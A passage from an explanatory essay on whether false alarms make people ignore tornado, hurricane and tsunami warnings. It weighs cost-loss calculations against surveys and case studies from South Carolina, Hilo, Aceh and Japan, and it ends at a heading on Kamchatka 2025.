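Under the cost–loss rule, a road crew that pays $1,000 to salt a road and faces a $5,000 penalty if the road freezes unsalted should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%. The crew therefore saves money by obeying its frost warnings even if three in four are false alarms. Salting after 100 such warnings costs $100,000, while ignoring them costs $125,000 in penalties for the 25 nights when the road freezes.

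The calculation is harder for a family under a tornado warning, because one in four is the chance of a tornado somewhere in the warned area, and the chance that it hits their house is far smaller. If, for illustration, a tornado in the area would hit a given house one time in a thousand, the chance for each warning is 1 in 4,000. Half an hour in the basement is then worthwhile if the family would give up more than 2,000 hours, about twelve weeks, to avoid being upstairs when a tornado hits. Sheltering seems an easy choice if the tornado is strong or the house is flimsy, but it is a close decision if the tornado is weak and the house is solid.

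If forecasters halved false alarms without missing any more tornadoes, warnings would be right 40% of the time, and the 2,000-hour figure would fall only to 1,250. How well the house is built probably matters more to the family's decision than this improvement. Turning on the television and moving close to the basement disrupts the family much less than spending half an hour in it, so it is worth doing at a much lower probability.

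If a family already knows that one tornado warning in four comes true, then by Bayes' rule another false alarm should hardly change its credence in the next warning. In a county where only one warning in ten comes true, a family should have lower credence in each warning and can reasonably shelter less often.

Forecasters can use the same rule to set their threshold, but they need to apply it to the warnings they would add or drop. In the table, raising the required evidence from moderate to high removes 103 warnings, of which 16 (about one in six) were right, compared with one in four for the whole set. Dropping them makes sense only if the burden of sheltering is more than about a sixth of the loss it avoids.

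This assumes that people obey every warning, however many have been false. Roulston and Smith instead let the share of people who obey depend on the false alarm ratio, so the best threshold also depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. The next table illustrates this with the same 1,000 storms and invented shares of people who obey. Acting costs 1, and an unprotected person who is hit loses 10. For simplicity, the table assumes that every tornado would hit the listener, so someone who ignores all warnings loses 1,000.

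| Evidence the forecaster demands | Average cost if everyone obeys | Share who obey | Average cost at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 594 | 50% | 797 |
| Moderate | 597 | 60% | 758 |
| High | 654 | 80% | 723 |
| Very high | 831 | 95% | 839 |

If everyone obeys, the low threshold has the lowest total loss of the four. If false alarms make people as much less likely to obey as the table assumes, the high threshold has the lowest total loss, although it means withholding some warnings that would have been worth obeying. According to *Socio-meteorology*, Roulston and Smith found that the thresholds in real warning systems make sense only if the cry-wolf effect exists. So the case for the change after 2011 depends heavily on whether false alarms make people less likely to obey.

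### Do false alarms cost lives?

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the local false alarm ratio was higher, after allowing for factors such as tornado strength and how much notice people had. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries, depending on how the study defined the local area and period.

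They estimated that the fall in the national false-alarm ratio over those years reduced deaths by 4–11%. Because false alarms and short notice did about equal harm, they doubted that the Weather Service could save lives by accepting more false alarms to give longer notice, or the reverse.

Simmons and Sutter could not observe how people responded to the warnings. Areas with high false alarm ratios might also have other conditions that make tornadoes deadlier, such as poor radar coverage or storms that are hard to see.

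*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examined how false alarms might lead to casualties, using a September 2012 internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. Respondents who thought the warning system made many errors trusted the Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical warning. The researchers also matched the answers with official records and found that people's impressions of accuracy partly reflected their area's actual record. This is a plausible path from false alarms to casualties, but the survey measured only what people said they would do. Trust may also affect how accurate people think the warnings are.

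Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone about their real behaviour, within weeks of 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio over about three years were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The researchers estimate that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of taking some action by about 18% and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

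That is a large effect, but it comes from comparing 804 people in only 17 counties, which may differ in many ways besides their false alarm ratios. Only 11% of the households sampled took part. Not having a family emergency plan lowered the odds of acting as much as a false alarm ratio 38 points higher did.

The strongest evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from the American South-East, where tornadoes kill the most people. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four online surveys there in 2016, with about 4,160 respondents in twelve states. They found no link between a county's actual false-alarm ratio and whether people said they had acted on a warning. Their estimates imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher raises the odds of acting by 6% in one pair of surveys and 3% in the other. The margins of error extend to falls of about 3% and 6% respectively, so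 any discouraging effect of false alarms there is probably much smaller than the 18% fall that Trainor and colleagues estimated.

Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with about 1% higher odds for each point. This may be partly an effect of memory, since people who sheltered unnecessarily have good reason to remember a false alarm. Asked how false alarms would affect them, 58% of respondents agreed that they would be more likely to listen to later warnings and follow the directions, while 38% agreed that they would second-guess them. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are unsure to issue the warning.

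*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in Japan's Kyushu region, found the opposite for floods. People who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among people who felt pleased or at ease when a warning turned out to be false. As in the American South-East, people's impressions of the false alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio where they lived.

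| Study | What the researchers measured | Link with the actual ratio | Link with people's impression of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries, 1986–2004 | Higher ratio, more casualties | Not measured |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Stated response to a hypothetical warning, 4,006 people | Partly shapes impressions of accuracy | Less accurate, so less trust and less response |
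| Trainor and colleagues | Reported response to a recent event, 804 people | Higher ratio, less action | None |
| Lim and colleagues | Reported response to past warnings, about 4,160 people | None | Higher ratio, slightly more action |
| Kyushu flood study | Evacuation, 997 people | Unrelated to people's impressions | Higher ratio, less evacuation |

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things. Casualty figures cover everyone in a tornado's path, including people who never answer surveys, but they don't show why someone died. Surveys can collect people's reasons for what they did, but they rely on memory and honest answers. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within about a month, while Lim and colleagues asked about warnings that might have been years old and counted collecting supplies as acting on a warning.

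A survey that asks only whether people acted could miss a slower response. In Lim's surveys, 55% said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding what to do. A resident of Carnation, Washington, where a warning siren has gone off falsely many times, told the science magazine Nautilus that if it sounded again she would probably panic but wait to find out whether it was real. Such a survey would count her as responding, but with a tornado she might have only 15 minutes to act.

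People are also bad at estimating the false alarm ratio. In the South-East they rated the frequency of false alarms at 39 on a scale of 0 to 100, when the average ratio in their counties was about 88%. In Trainor's survey, 65% chose one of the two lowest points on a ten-point scale. The Weather Service doesn't announce that a warning was a false alarm or explain what happened, so people have to work it out for themselves.

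It is hard to see how a county's false alarm ratio could change what people do if they don't know it. Trainor and colleagues found an effect on behaviour but not on perception, and they acknowledge that part of the explanation is missing. People may follow neighbours and local habits that formed over years of false alarms, or the ratio may reflect some other difference among the 17 counties.

Respondents also meant different things by "false alarm". When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and a few of them said forecasters had lied. About 7% described a siren test or malfunction, and 2% said there is no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. In Kyushu, most people thought a flood warning was correct if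 the river reached a dangerous level, even without a flood. So two people who lived through the same warnings can honestly report very different numbers of false alarms.

Region may matter too. About 30% of Lim's respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been a false alarm, and the average false alarm ratio was very high. If people respond differently to a ratio of 60% than to one of 90%, the difference would be hard to detect in a survey of the South-East. But region can't explain everything, because people's impressions of the ratio also had opposite effects in different studies. *Socio-meteorology* cites a survey of 640 American students in which the odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1% for each point on the students' own estimate of the ratio. Lim's surveys found an effect of about the same size in the other direction.

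Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service has detailed statistics on its warnings but no data on how the public responds to them, so its records can't settle the question. On the present evidence, the cry-wolf effect for tornadoes is probably real in some places but small compared with other influences. The casualty study is the main reason to think it might be larger.

### Giving the probability with the warning

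Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn controlled how many false alarms people saw in an experiment with 354 University of Washington students. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes the results. The students played the road crew from the example above, with the same costs, and some got advice each night on whether to salt the road. The normal version advised salting on 45 nights, and 29 of those (64%) were false alarms. Another version advised salting on 56 nights, and 38 of those (68%) were false alarms.

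Student players who got the extra false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less and earned less, though the effect was moderate. Only two of the 11 extra recommendations were right, so obeying them would have cost $11,000 to avoid $10,000 in penalties, roughly break-even. But the advice as a whole was still well worth following, since 56 saltings cost $56,000 and avoided $90,000 in penalties. By the cost–loss rule, the players who stopped following it were wrong to do so, and a few nearly worthless warnings had made the good ones less useful.

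Making false alarms rarer than normal did not significantly improve compliance. Players who were told the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions than players whose advice only had fewer false alarms. Bolton and Katok got similar results in the game described earlier.

One reason may be that a frost-free night gives people little cause to distrust a forecaster who put the chance of frost at only 30%. Lim and colleagues credit Roulston and Smith with another argument for probabilities. A forecaster who issues yes-or-no warnings has to guess how many false alarms people will tolerate, while a probability lets each person decide. Taking shelter is harder for a hospital that needs an hour to move its patients than for a family sitting next to its basement, so they should act at different probabilities.

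*The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* compared the Weather Service's current warning map, which shows only the outline of the warned area, with five versions that also showed probabilities. In two experiments, people who saw the probabilities understood the chance of a tornado better and trusted the forecast more. However, colour-coding the probabilities led to several misunderstandings.

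## Hurricane evacuations

A needless hurricane evacuation can mean several days away from home and many hours in traffic, whereas a false tornado warning keeps a family in the basement for half an hour. Officials also have to decide much earlier than for a tornado. According to The Conversation, clearing a stretch of the North Carolina coast takes 17 to 33 hours, depending on the place, and a hurricane can change course in that time. Emergency managers have long worried that people who evacuate unnecessarily will stay home next time. Two hurricanes in eight weeks tested that concern in South Carolina in 1996.

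### Two evacuations in eight weeks

In July 1996 Hurricane Bertha moved north, about 200 miles off Florida and Georgia. Forecasters first expected it to come ashore in South Carolina, and South Carolina's governor ordered people to leave the areas nearest the sea. The forecast track then shifted east, and Bertha struck North Carolina on 12 July. Forecasters first expected a later storm, Fran, to land near Savannah, Georgia, but kept moving the predicted landfall north. The governor ordered another evacuation, and on 5 September Fran also came ashore in North Carolina. Both warnings were false alarms for South Carolina, though the hurricanes did great damage in North Carolina.

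*Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) describes a survey that Dow and Susan Cutter carried out in South Carolina less than two weeks after Hurricane Fran. Interviewers spoke to 128 residents in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large grocery and discount stores. Of these, 42% had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha and 60% for Fran. About three-quarters had made the same choice both times.

People who left gave many reasons, including the governor's order, media reports and the safety of children and pets. Most of those who stayed doubted that the storm would hit them hard or thought their homes were safe. When the interviewers asked whether they would leave for another hurricane, about a third said yes, 48% said it depended and 21% said no. Only a few of those who said no blamed false alarms, and one complained that "Government leaders cried wolf too often". Of all those who said no,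 81% had not left for either storm, so the trouble of a needless trip could not have deterred them.

Dow concluded that crying wolf had played only a minor role. The rise from 42% to 60% is weak evidence for that by itself, because Fran was the more frightening storm. Its winds were about 115 mph at landfall, while Bertha's were 105 mph at landfall and only 80 mph for most of its approach. Fran's strength could have hidden any loss of trust among residents after Bertha.

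### North Carolina as a comparison

The official survey of the same storms helps with this problem because it covered both states. *Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina* (Baker 1997) reports on 815 telephone interviews for the US Army Corps of Engineers, about half of them around Myrtle Beach and half in south-eastern North Carolina. Bertha was a false alarm for the first group and a hit for the second. If the false alarm had made people sceptical, the response to Fran, relative to Bertha, should have been weaker in South Carolina than in North Carolina.

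| | South Carolina | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Left for Bertha | 34% | 44% |
| Left for Fran | 49% | 57% |
| Left for Fran, among those who had left for Bertha | 89% | 91% |
| Left for Fran, among those who had stayed for Bertha | 29% | 28% |
| Left for Bertha, among those who heard they must | 56% | 81% |
| Left for Fran, among those who heard they must | 70% | 90% |

Evacuation rose by 15 percentage points in South Carolina and 13 in North Carolina from Hurricane Bertha to Hurricane Fran. The share of Bertha evacuees who left again for Fran was almost the same in both states. South Carolinians who heard that they had to leave were also more likely to obey for Fran, even though the order for Bertha had proved unnecessary. Fewer than one in ten of the residents who stayed for Fran said it was because they had left unnecessarily in the past.

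The comparison is not perfect. In South Carolina, the share of people who understood that they had to leave rose from 29% for Bertha to 44% for Fran, a bigger rise than in North Carolina, and this may have offset some loss of trust. Also, only about 14 of the South Carolina respondents who left for Bertha stayed home for Fran, so the survey could easily have missed a modest cry-wolf effect, though it makes a large one unlikely.

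The two surveys differ on how much officials influence evacuation. Dow thought they had little influence on residents and saw a significant loss of credibility. Residents named the Weather Channel, a cable television station, as the most reliable source more often than the governor's office. But Baker found that 48% of those who left for Fran in South Carolina cited advice or orders from elected officials as a reason. In the zone nearest the sea, 81% of people who heard that they must leave did so, compared with 44% of those who heard nothing from officials. People can rely on television for facts about a storm and still wait for an order before leaving. Dow's figures also don't show that false alarms caused the loss of credibility, since the sources that residents considered reliable changed little between the storms.

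### Judging each storm separately

More hurricanes threatened the state over the next three years. *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd* (Dow and Cutter, 2000) followed 123 residents of Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach, through six of them.

| Storm | Date | Highest wind, mph | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha | July 1996 | 115 | 38% |
| Fran | September 1996 | 121 | 46% |
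| Bonnie | August 1998 | 115 | 44% |
| Dennis | August–September 1999 | 104 | 17% |
| Floyd | September 1999 | 155 | 84% |
| Irene | October 1999 | 109 | 7% |

The wind speeds are each storm's peak, which may have come long before or after people decided whether to leave. The share who left still follows wind speed much more closely than the number of earlier false alarms. Bonnie had the same peak wind as Bertha, and slightly more people left for it, even though two storms had missed by then. Four had missed by the time Floyd approached, and 84% left. Irene is the only storm with a possible sign of fatigue. It was a little stronger than Dennis at its peak, but fewer than half as many people left. The huge traffic jams during Floyd's evacuation a few weeks earlier might have discouraged people, but the difference amounts to only about a dozen people, and the two storms took different tracks.

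The residents had become experienced judges of hurricanes. Most of them (63%) had received at least five official evacuation advisories. During a storm, two-thirds either left the Weather Channel on all day or checked it every hour. But 27% thought the governor overestimated the risks, and about as many thought the Weather Channel did. In 1998, 47 of the residents had said that whether they left next time would depend on the storm's severity, and 85% of these left for Floyd. Their stated intentions matched their behaviour fairly well, which is often not the case in surveys.

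A track forecast that misses by a hundred miles is still much better than a guess, so Bayes' rule supports judging forecasts by where the storm lands, not just by whether it hits home. Suppose, for illustration, that residents of South Carolina give even odds that forecasters know where a storm is heading. Forecasters who know would give each of the Carolinas a 40% chance of landfall, while someone who knew only that a hurricane was off Florida would give each 15%. The storm then hits North Carolina. A resident who notes only that it missed South Carolina multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.85, and credence in the forecasters falls from 50% to 41%. A resident who also notes where it landed uses more of the evidence and multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.15, and credence rises to 73%.

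However, the 123 residents were not typical. They had agreed to further surveys and answered by post, and people who had tired of warnings may have been less likely to reply. In a random telephone survey after Floyd, 62% of Horry County respondents said they had left, compared with 84% of the group that Dow and Cutter followed. Some members of that group had also decided to stay because of the misses. Of the 15 who stayed for Floyd and gave a main reason, four cited past experience.

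### "It could have hit" and "it did not hit"

Experiments on near misses give more reason to worry. In this research, a near miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, didn't. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied how much flood insurance people buy and whether they evacuate from a hurricane. According to a press release on Newswise, the participants included members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance than those who hadn't, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate.

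Dillon and colleagues consider this a mistake, and they are right under the conditions of the experiments. The participants had information suggesting that the risk was high, and escaping by luck does not change a known risk. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the risk so well, so a miss can be a reason to lower their estimate a little.

According to Dillon's *Close encounters*, a later explanation for people who work on disasters, the effect of a near miss depends on how someone interprets it. A person can see it as a disaster that did not happen, conclude that the home or town can withstand such storms, and prepare less. Dillon calls this a resilient near miss. A person can also see it as a disaster that almost happened, which Dillon calls a vulnerable near miss, and become more likely to act than someone with the first interpretation. Dillon thinks near misses mainly change how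 dangerous a hurricane seems, and have much less effect on how likely people think it is. Repeating the odds may therefore do little to persuade someone who feels safe to act, and describing the harm that nearly happened may do more.

This distinction could reconcile the experiments with South Carolina's behaviour in 1996. Bertha caused $135 million of insured losses, mostly a short drive up the coast, and its winds reached South Carolina too, so residents were unlikely to conclude that hurricanes were harmless. But this is a guess about what they were thinking, and the design of the experiments is another possible explanation. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that the earlier near-miss findings came from hypothetical scenarios. A participant who reads about a lucky escape has not boarded up windows,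 watched the forecast for three days or seen a neighbour's roof come off.

De Wolf and colleagues studied a real near miss instead. They interviewed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida over five days in 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached, and questioned 255 of them again several months after it passed without making landfall in the state. People were less worried about flooding the second time. That is weak evidence of complacency, because almost anyone would worry more with a major hurricane on the way than months later. To show that the near miss had made people complacent, the researchers would have needed to know how worried people were before Dorian formed, or how they responded to the next storm.

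### False alarms and misses in an experiment

The near-miss studies concern escapes from danger and do not establish how much people blame the forecaster. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes an online experiment in which members of the British public received forecasts of varying quality. In each of ten seasons, participants received 500 points and a forecast of the probability that the season would be extreme. Any forecast of 60% or more came with a warning. Participants then said how much they would pay for protection against the losses of an extreme season.

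The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three forecasting systems. One gave the true probabilities, the second often replaced a low probability with a high one, and the third often did the reverse. After nine seasons, everyone got accurate forecasts for the tenth, so any remaining differences between the groups came from experience with the earlier forecasts. The percentages below are the averages the design would produce.

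| System in the first nine seasons | Seasons with a warning | Warnings that were false | Payment for protection in season ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 27.5% | Baseline |
| Prone to false alarms | 83% | 56.5% | Lower after a warning, unchanged without one |
| Prone to misses | 17% | 82.5% | Higher with or without a warning |

People who had lived through many false alarms paid less for protection when a warning came, a cry-wolf effect. The warnings they had received put the chance of an extreme season at 70.5% on average, but only 43.5% of the warned seasons were extreme. Because these forecasts were overconfident, a participant who could not know that the system had improved had good reason to discount the next warning.

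The system prone to misses gave few warnings, and its false alarm ratio was even higher than that of the system prone to false alarms. People who had used it still paid more, though they should have ignored its warnings if they were responding only to that ratio. They probably did so because so many extreme seasons had come without a warning that they thought extremes were common. People seem to learn how dangerous the world is as well as losing faith in an inaccurate forecaster, so a history of misses can make them more cautious even while it lowers their opinion of the forecasts.

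Both effects were much smaller than the effect of the forecast probability. Participants in all three groups still paid more when the stated chance of an extreme season was higher, although those used to misses responded less to that chance when they got a warning. This agrees with the salting and token games, in which stating probabilities also helped. However, participants played for points, and nine rounds in one sitting don't closely resemble hurricanes spread over several years. The experiment's main advantage over the coastal surveys is random assignment, which rules out the possibility that people with worse forecasts differed in some other way.

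### Storms since 2016

Hurricane Dorian was the fourth evacuation in four years for many people in the Southeast (Insurance Journal, *Hurricane Dorian Means 4th Evacuation in 4 Years for Many Southeast Residents*, 2019). Early estimates were that 70–75% of coastal South Carolinians left for Florence in 2018, up from 64% for Matthew in 2016. For Dorian, the Horry County emergency coordinator estimated that only 15–40% of residents had left the evacuation zones around Myrtle Beach, according to SCETV, the state's public broadcaster.

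The fall from Florence to Dorian is weak evidence of fatigue, because the estimates for Florence cover the whole coast, those for Dorian cover only part of it, and the storms were different. The rise from Matthew to Florence is no stronger as evidence against fatigue. Each storm gives researchers only one more observation of a whole coast, and they can't rerun it with a different history of false alarms.

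Records of individual movements could help more. *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data* (Darzi, Frias-Martinez and Ghader, 2021) uses phone locations to reconstruct evacuations during Hurricane Irma in 2017. These data show where people went, so researchers don't have to rely on what people remember or say they intend to do. By following the same phones through several storms, researchers could compare people who left for a storm that missed with neighbours who stayed, and see who left for the next one. Those who left the first time would probably be more cautious to begin with, so the comparison would also need to account for how each person behaved before the false alarm.

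## Tsunami warnings

Forecasters can follow a hurricane for days, but a tsunami warning begins with an earthquake that nobody predicted. Instruments detect the earthquake within minutes but can't show whether it raised a dangerous wave until the wave passes a gauge or reaches a coast. People who live nearby can't wait for that, so forecasters sometimes warn of a wave that turns out to be tiny or absent.

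An earthquake causes a tsunami when it suddenly lifts or drops part of the sea floor, along with the water above it. Strong earthquakes don't always do this. USGS's *Tsunami threat real in Hawaii* (1994) says that a large earthquake may produce little or no tsunami "for reasons that are not clear". Early estimates of an earthquake's strength can also be badly wrong. When an earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula in July 2025, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii sent its first message ten minutes later. Based on an estimated magnitude of 8.0, the message described a possible danger only to Russian and Japanese coasts within 300 km. The actual magnitude was 8.8, which means the earthquake released about sixteen times as much energy as first estimated. More than an hour after the earthquake, the center issued a warning for Hawaii and stated that wave heights "cannot be predicted"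 (Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, 2025).

Forecasters have more time to check a warning when the tsunami starts far away. A tsunami takes about four and a half hours to reach Hawaii from the central Aleutian Islands and about 15 hours from South America. But checking doesn't always end the alarm quickly. After a magnitude 8.6 earthquake off Sumatra in April 2012, Indonesian meteorologists watched offshore buoys and were confident that a large wave was unlikely, as Arshad reported in *Asian tsunami warnings test post-2004 systems* (2012). Even so, the tsunami watch for the Indian Ocean lasted for hours. In *Tsunami warnings improving but still not ideal, expert says* (2012), the earthquake scientist Huilin Xing estimated that it would take years to make warnings accurate enough to avoid needless evacuations.

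### Hilo, 1960

On 1 April 1946 a tsunami from the Aleutians reached Hawaii without warning and killed 159 people, 96 of them in the town of Hilo. Three years later the United States set up a warning system, which correctly predicted when tsunamis would arrive in 1952, 1957 and 1960 (Schmidt, *Hawaii tsunami ushers in a Pacific-wide warning system*, 2016). But an accurate arrival time does not show how large the wave will be. USGS lists the 1952 tsunami as too small to cause damage in Hawaii and the 1957 one as damaging. Atwater, Cisternas and colleagues report in *Surviving a Tsunami* (1999) that several alerts before 1960 had ended with little damage.

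On Saturday 21 May 1960, an earthquake in Chile put Hawaii on alert again. Only a small wave reached Hilo, and officials cancelled the alert that evening. On Sunday a far larger earthquake struck the same coast. Officials issued a warning at 6:47 pm, and Hilo's sirens sounded at 8:35 pm. The first wave arrived just after midnight and rose about four feet above normal. The second rose nine feet. The third, at 1:04 am, was a nearly vertical wall of water 20 feet high. The tsunami killed 61 people in Hilo and badly injured 282.

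Roy Lachman, a psychologist then teaching in Hilo, and his colleagues William Bonk and Maurice Tatsuoka interviewed 327 adults from the affected districts. Of these, 309 had heard the siren, and the other 18 had been asleep or at the cinema. Of those who heard it, 127 left before the waves struck and 182 did not. Johnston reproduces these counts in *Personal Accounts from Survivors of the Hilo Tsunamis of 1946 and 1960* (2003). The next table gives the 294 answers to a question about what people did when they heard the siren.

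| Response to the siren | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Waited for further information | 131 | 45% |
| Left | 94 | 32% |
| Carried on as normal | 44 | 15% |
| Something else | 25 | 9% |

The largest group therefore neither ignored the siren nor left when it sounded. The authorities had changed its meaning a few months earlier. Under the old code, the first siren meant that a warning was in force, the second meant that people should leave, and the third came just before the waves. Under the new code, a single signal meant "leave immediately". Atwater and colleagues report that only about a third of the people who heard the siren took it as an order to leave immediately, and most expected another signal. According to the civil defence log, the sirens sounded five times in 15 minutes, which probably added to the confusion.

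The residents did not realize they were confused about the siren. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Lost in Translation*, Lachman recalls that almost all of them said they knew what it meant, but the telephone book, the official source, described it only as an "alert" and gave no instructions.

Other information also misled people. Radio stations reported that the waves at Tahiti had been only three feet high, and some people concluded that they were safe and went to bed. But reefs and steep offshore slopes protect Tahiti, so a small wave there did not mean a small wave in Hilo. After the first wave had crested in Hilo, one station reported that no wave had arrived and that it was now expected half an hour later. A police officer told Carol Brown, a 16-year-old who had gone out of town, that the danger had passed. She was back in a low part of Hilo when the third wave lifted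 the house off its foundations, but she survived. In the Waiakea district, people stayed because the larger tsunami of 1946 had done little damage there.

False alarms played a part too. One survivor, Anita Matthews, remembered so many alerts that week that her husband dismissed the real one as "just another false alarm". Another, Laura Yuen Chock, had fetched her parents from their waterfront store every time the sirens blew. On the Sunday her father insisted on going back because he also expected a false alarm, and she drove them there at about 11 pm. The Pacific Tsunami Museum and others recorded these interviews decades later, and only with survivors.

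Johnston's figures record what people did but not why, so it is hard to say how many stayed for this reason. The 44 who carried on as normal are the most likely to have dismissed the warning, though some may have misunderstood it. Some of the 131 who waited may have done so because earlier alerts had come to nothing, but the old siren code also required people to wait. Some people stayed near the water without doubting the warning. The civil defence staff, who had ordered the sirens, remained in a headquarters about 100 yards from the bay until 12:53 am. According to Lachman, their chief knew that he needed to be 50 feet above sea level but thought this meant 50 feet back from the water. The unclear signal probably kept more people in Hilo that night than the false alarms did.

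Even a resident who remembered every false alarm had reason to leave. Suppose this resident initially thought it equally likely that the chance of a destructive wave was 25% for every warning or 5% for every warning. After three harmless alarms, credence in the higher figure should fall from 50% to 33%. The chance of a destructive wave at the next warning would fall from 15% to about 12%, which is still high enough to justify spending the night with relatives uphill. Sunday's warning was also more credible than Saturday's because the second earthquake had released more than 30 times as much energy as the first, and radio stations were reporting destruction in Chile.

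### Aceh, 2012

The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami devastated the Indonesian province of Aceh. *Survey and Analysis on the Mass Evacuation of the People* (Goto, Innami and colleagues, 2013) found that when a magnitude 8.6 earthquake struck offshore on 11 April 2012, more than 100,000 people in the provincial capital, Banda Aceh, tried to flee inland and met heavy traffic jams. No wave higher than a metre reached the coast.

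*Societal acceptance of unnecessary evacuation* (McCaughey, Mundzir and colleagues, 2017) used this event to test whether a needless evacuation makes people less willing to leave next time. In its sample of 800 people, 86% had evacuated, and 94% said they would do so again after a similar earthquake. The study found no support for the idea that the false alarm had put people off. How frightened people remembered being explained their decisions better than how high they thought the risk was and how useful they expected leaving to be.

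Aceh also offers evidence of how people behaved in actual earthquakes, which is stronger than what they say they would do in a future one. Jones (2023) describes earthquakes in 2007, 2008 and 2010 that caused no tsunami but still set off panicked evacuations. Another earthquake followed in January 2012. By April, people had already had several false alarms, and most of them still left. Jones doesn't report how many people left each time, and many coastal residents stayed in 2010, so evacuation rates may have gradually declined.

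The result may not apply far beyond Aceh, where people had felt the ground shake and remembered the 2004 tsunami. False alarms do not easily reduce such fear, but people who hear a siren about an earthquake across an ocean have only the officials' warning to rely on.

### Port Alberni, 2018

Tsunami sirens woke Port Alberni, a town on Canada's Vancouver Island with no recent catastrophe, in the early hours of 23 January 2018. People evacuated, but no tsunami came. A later survey of 457 households found a partial let-down (a false alarm makes people less concerned) among those inside the area that a tsunami could flood, and a partial wake-up (it makes them more concerned) among those outside it.

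The let-down did not amount to general indifference. Households inside the danger zone rated the risk no differently after the event, and they worried more about future evacuations than households outside it. They also said they intended more strongly to make an emergency plan, although they were no more likely to have one already.

People's experience of the evacuation made a clearer difference. Those who had difficulty leaving were significantly less willing to leave again, more worried and more critical of the decision to evacuate. This survey also recorded intentions rather than behaviour, and people who had difficulty may have differed from their neighbours beforehand. But it suggests that problems such as blocked roads, as well as false alarms, can make people less willing to evacuate. Officials can fix roads and routes without raising their threshold for issuing a warning.

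### Japan, 2006 to 2011

The best-known claim that false tsunami alarms lead to deaths concerns Japan. In November 2006, a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Kuril Islands prompted warnings along the Pacific coast of northern Japan, but the tsunami was harmless. Muir-Wood (2017), in *Friday 13th and the Long-Term Cost of False Alarms*, argues that this experience made many people less inclined to evacuate in March 2011, when a tsunami drowned about 20,000 people. Muir-Wood, who works for a risk-modelling company, cites no survey for this.

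In *Evacuation Decisions during the Great East Japan Earthquake* (2023), Schmöcker, Ji and colleagues analysed 10,384 responses to a Japanese government survey of survivors from August 2011. Other things being equal, the odds of evacuating were about 1.5 times as high for people who had heard the tsunami warning as for those who had not. People were also more likely to leave where the warning came sooner. Schmöcker and colleagues estimate that about 3% fewer people evacuated and survived for each minute the warning was delayed, although they had warning times only by prefecture. People who had prepared for a tsunami were also more likely to leave.

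Hearing a warning affected whether people left, so false alarms can't have made the public ignore warnings altogether. But warnings might have led even more people to leave if the 2006 alarm had never happened. The analysis doesn't measure people's experience of earlier alarms, leaves out everyone who died, and explains only a small part of why some people left and others stayed.

Muir-Wood attributes the deaths to distrust of the warning, but people may instead have died because they trusted a forecast that was too low. Three minutes after the earthquake, Japan's weather agency forecast a tsunami of 3 metres for Iwate prefecture and 6 metres for Miyagi. About 25 minutes later it raised these figures to 6 and 10 metres. The water reached as high as 40.5 metres in the Iwate city of Miyako. Someone behind a tall sea wall who heard "3 metres" could have stayed because they believed the forecast.

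The two explanations can also combine, since a person who had seen earlier waves fall short of the forecast might have heard 3 metres and expected only one. To separate them, researchers would need to know what height each person heard, how high the nearest wall was, and whether the person thought of earlier alarms. Without that information, the claim about 2006 is plausible but unproven, and the low forecast is at least as good an explanation.

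Muir-Wood also uses a calculation to show why agencies should ration warnings. Suppose a community has a 10% chance of a dangerous flood in the next 20 years, the flood would put 5,000 people in grave danger, and one recent false alarm would lead 1% of them to ignore the order to evacuate. The expected number of deaths from that false alarm is then five.

This calculation leaves out the chance that the flood was real when officials issued the alarm. If a third of the 5,000 would have obeyed, roughly as in Hilo, a warning of a real flood would save about 1,670 lives. Under Muir-Wood's assumptions, withholding the warning to protect trust would save lives only if the chance of a flood that day were below about 0.3%. Even if the false alarm led 10% to ignore the next order, the break-even chance would be only 3%. Fatigue would have to be much worse than this to justify staying silent about a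 serious threat.

### Kamchatka, 2025

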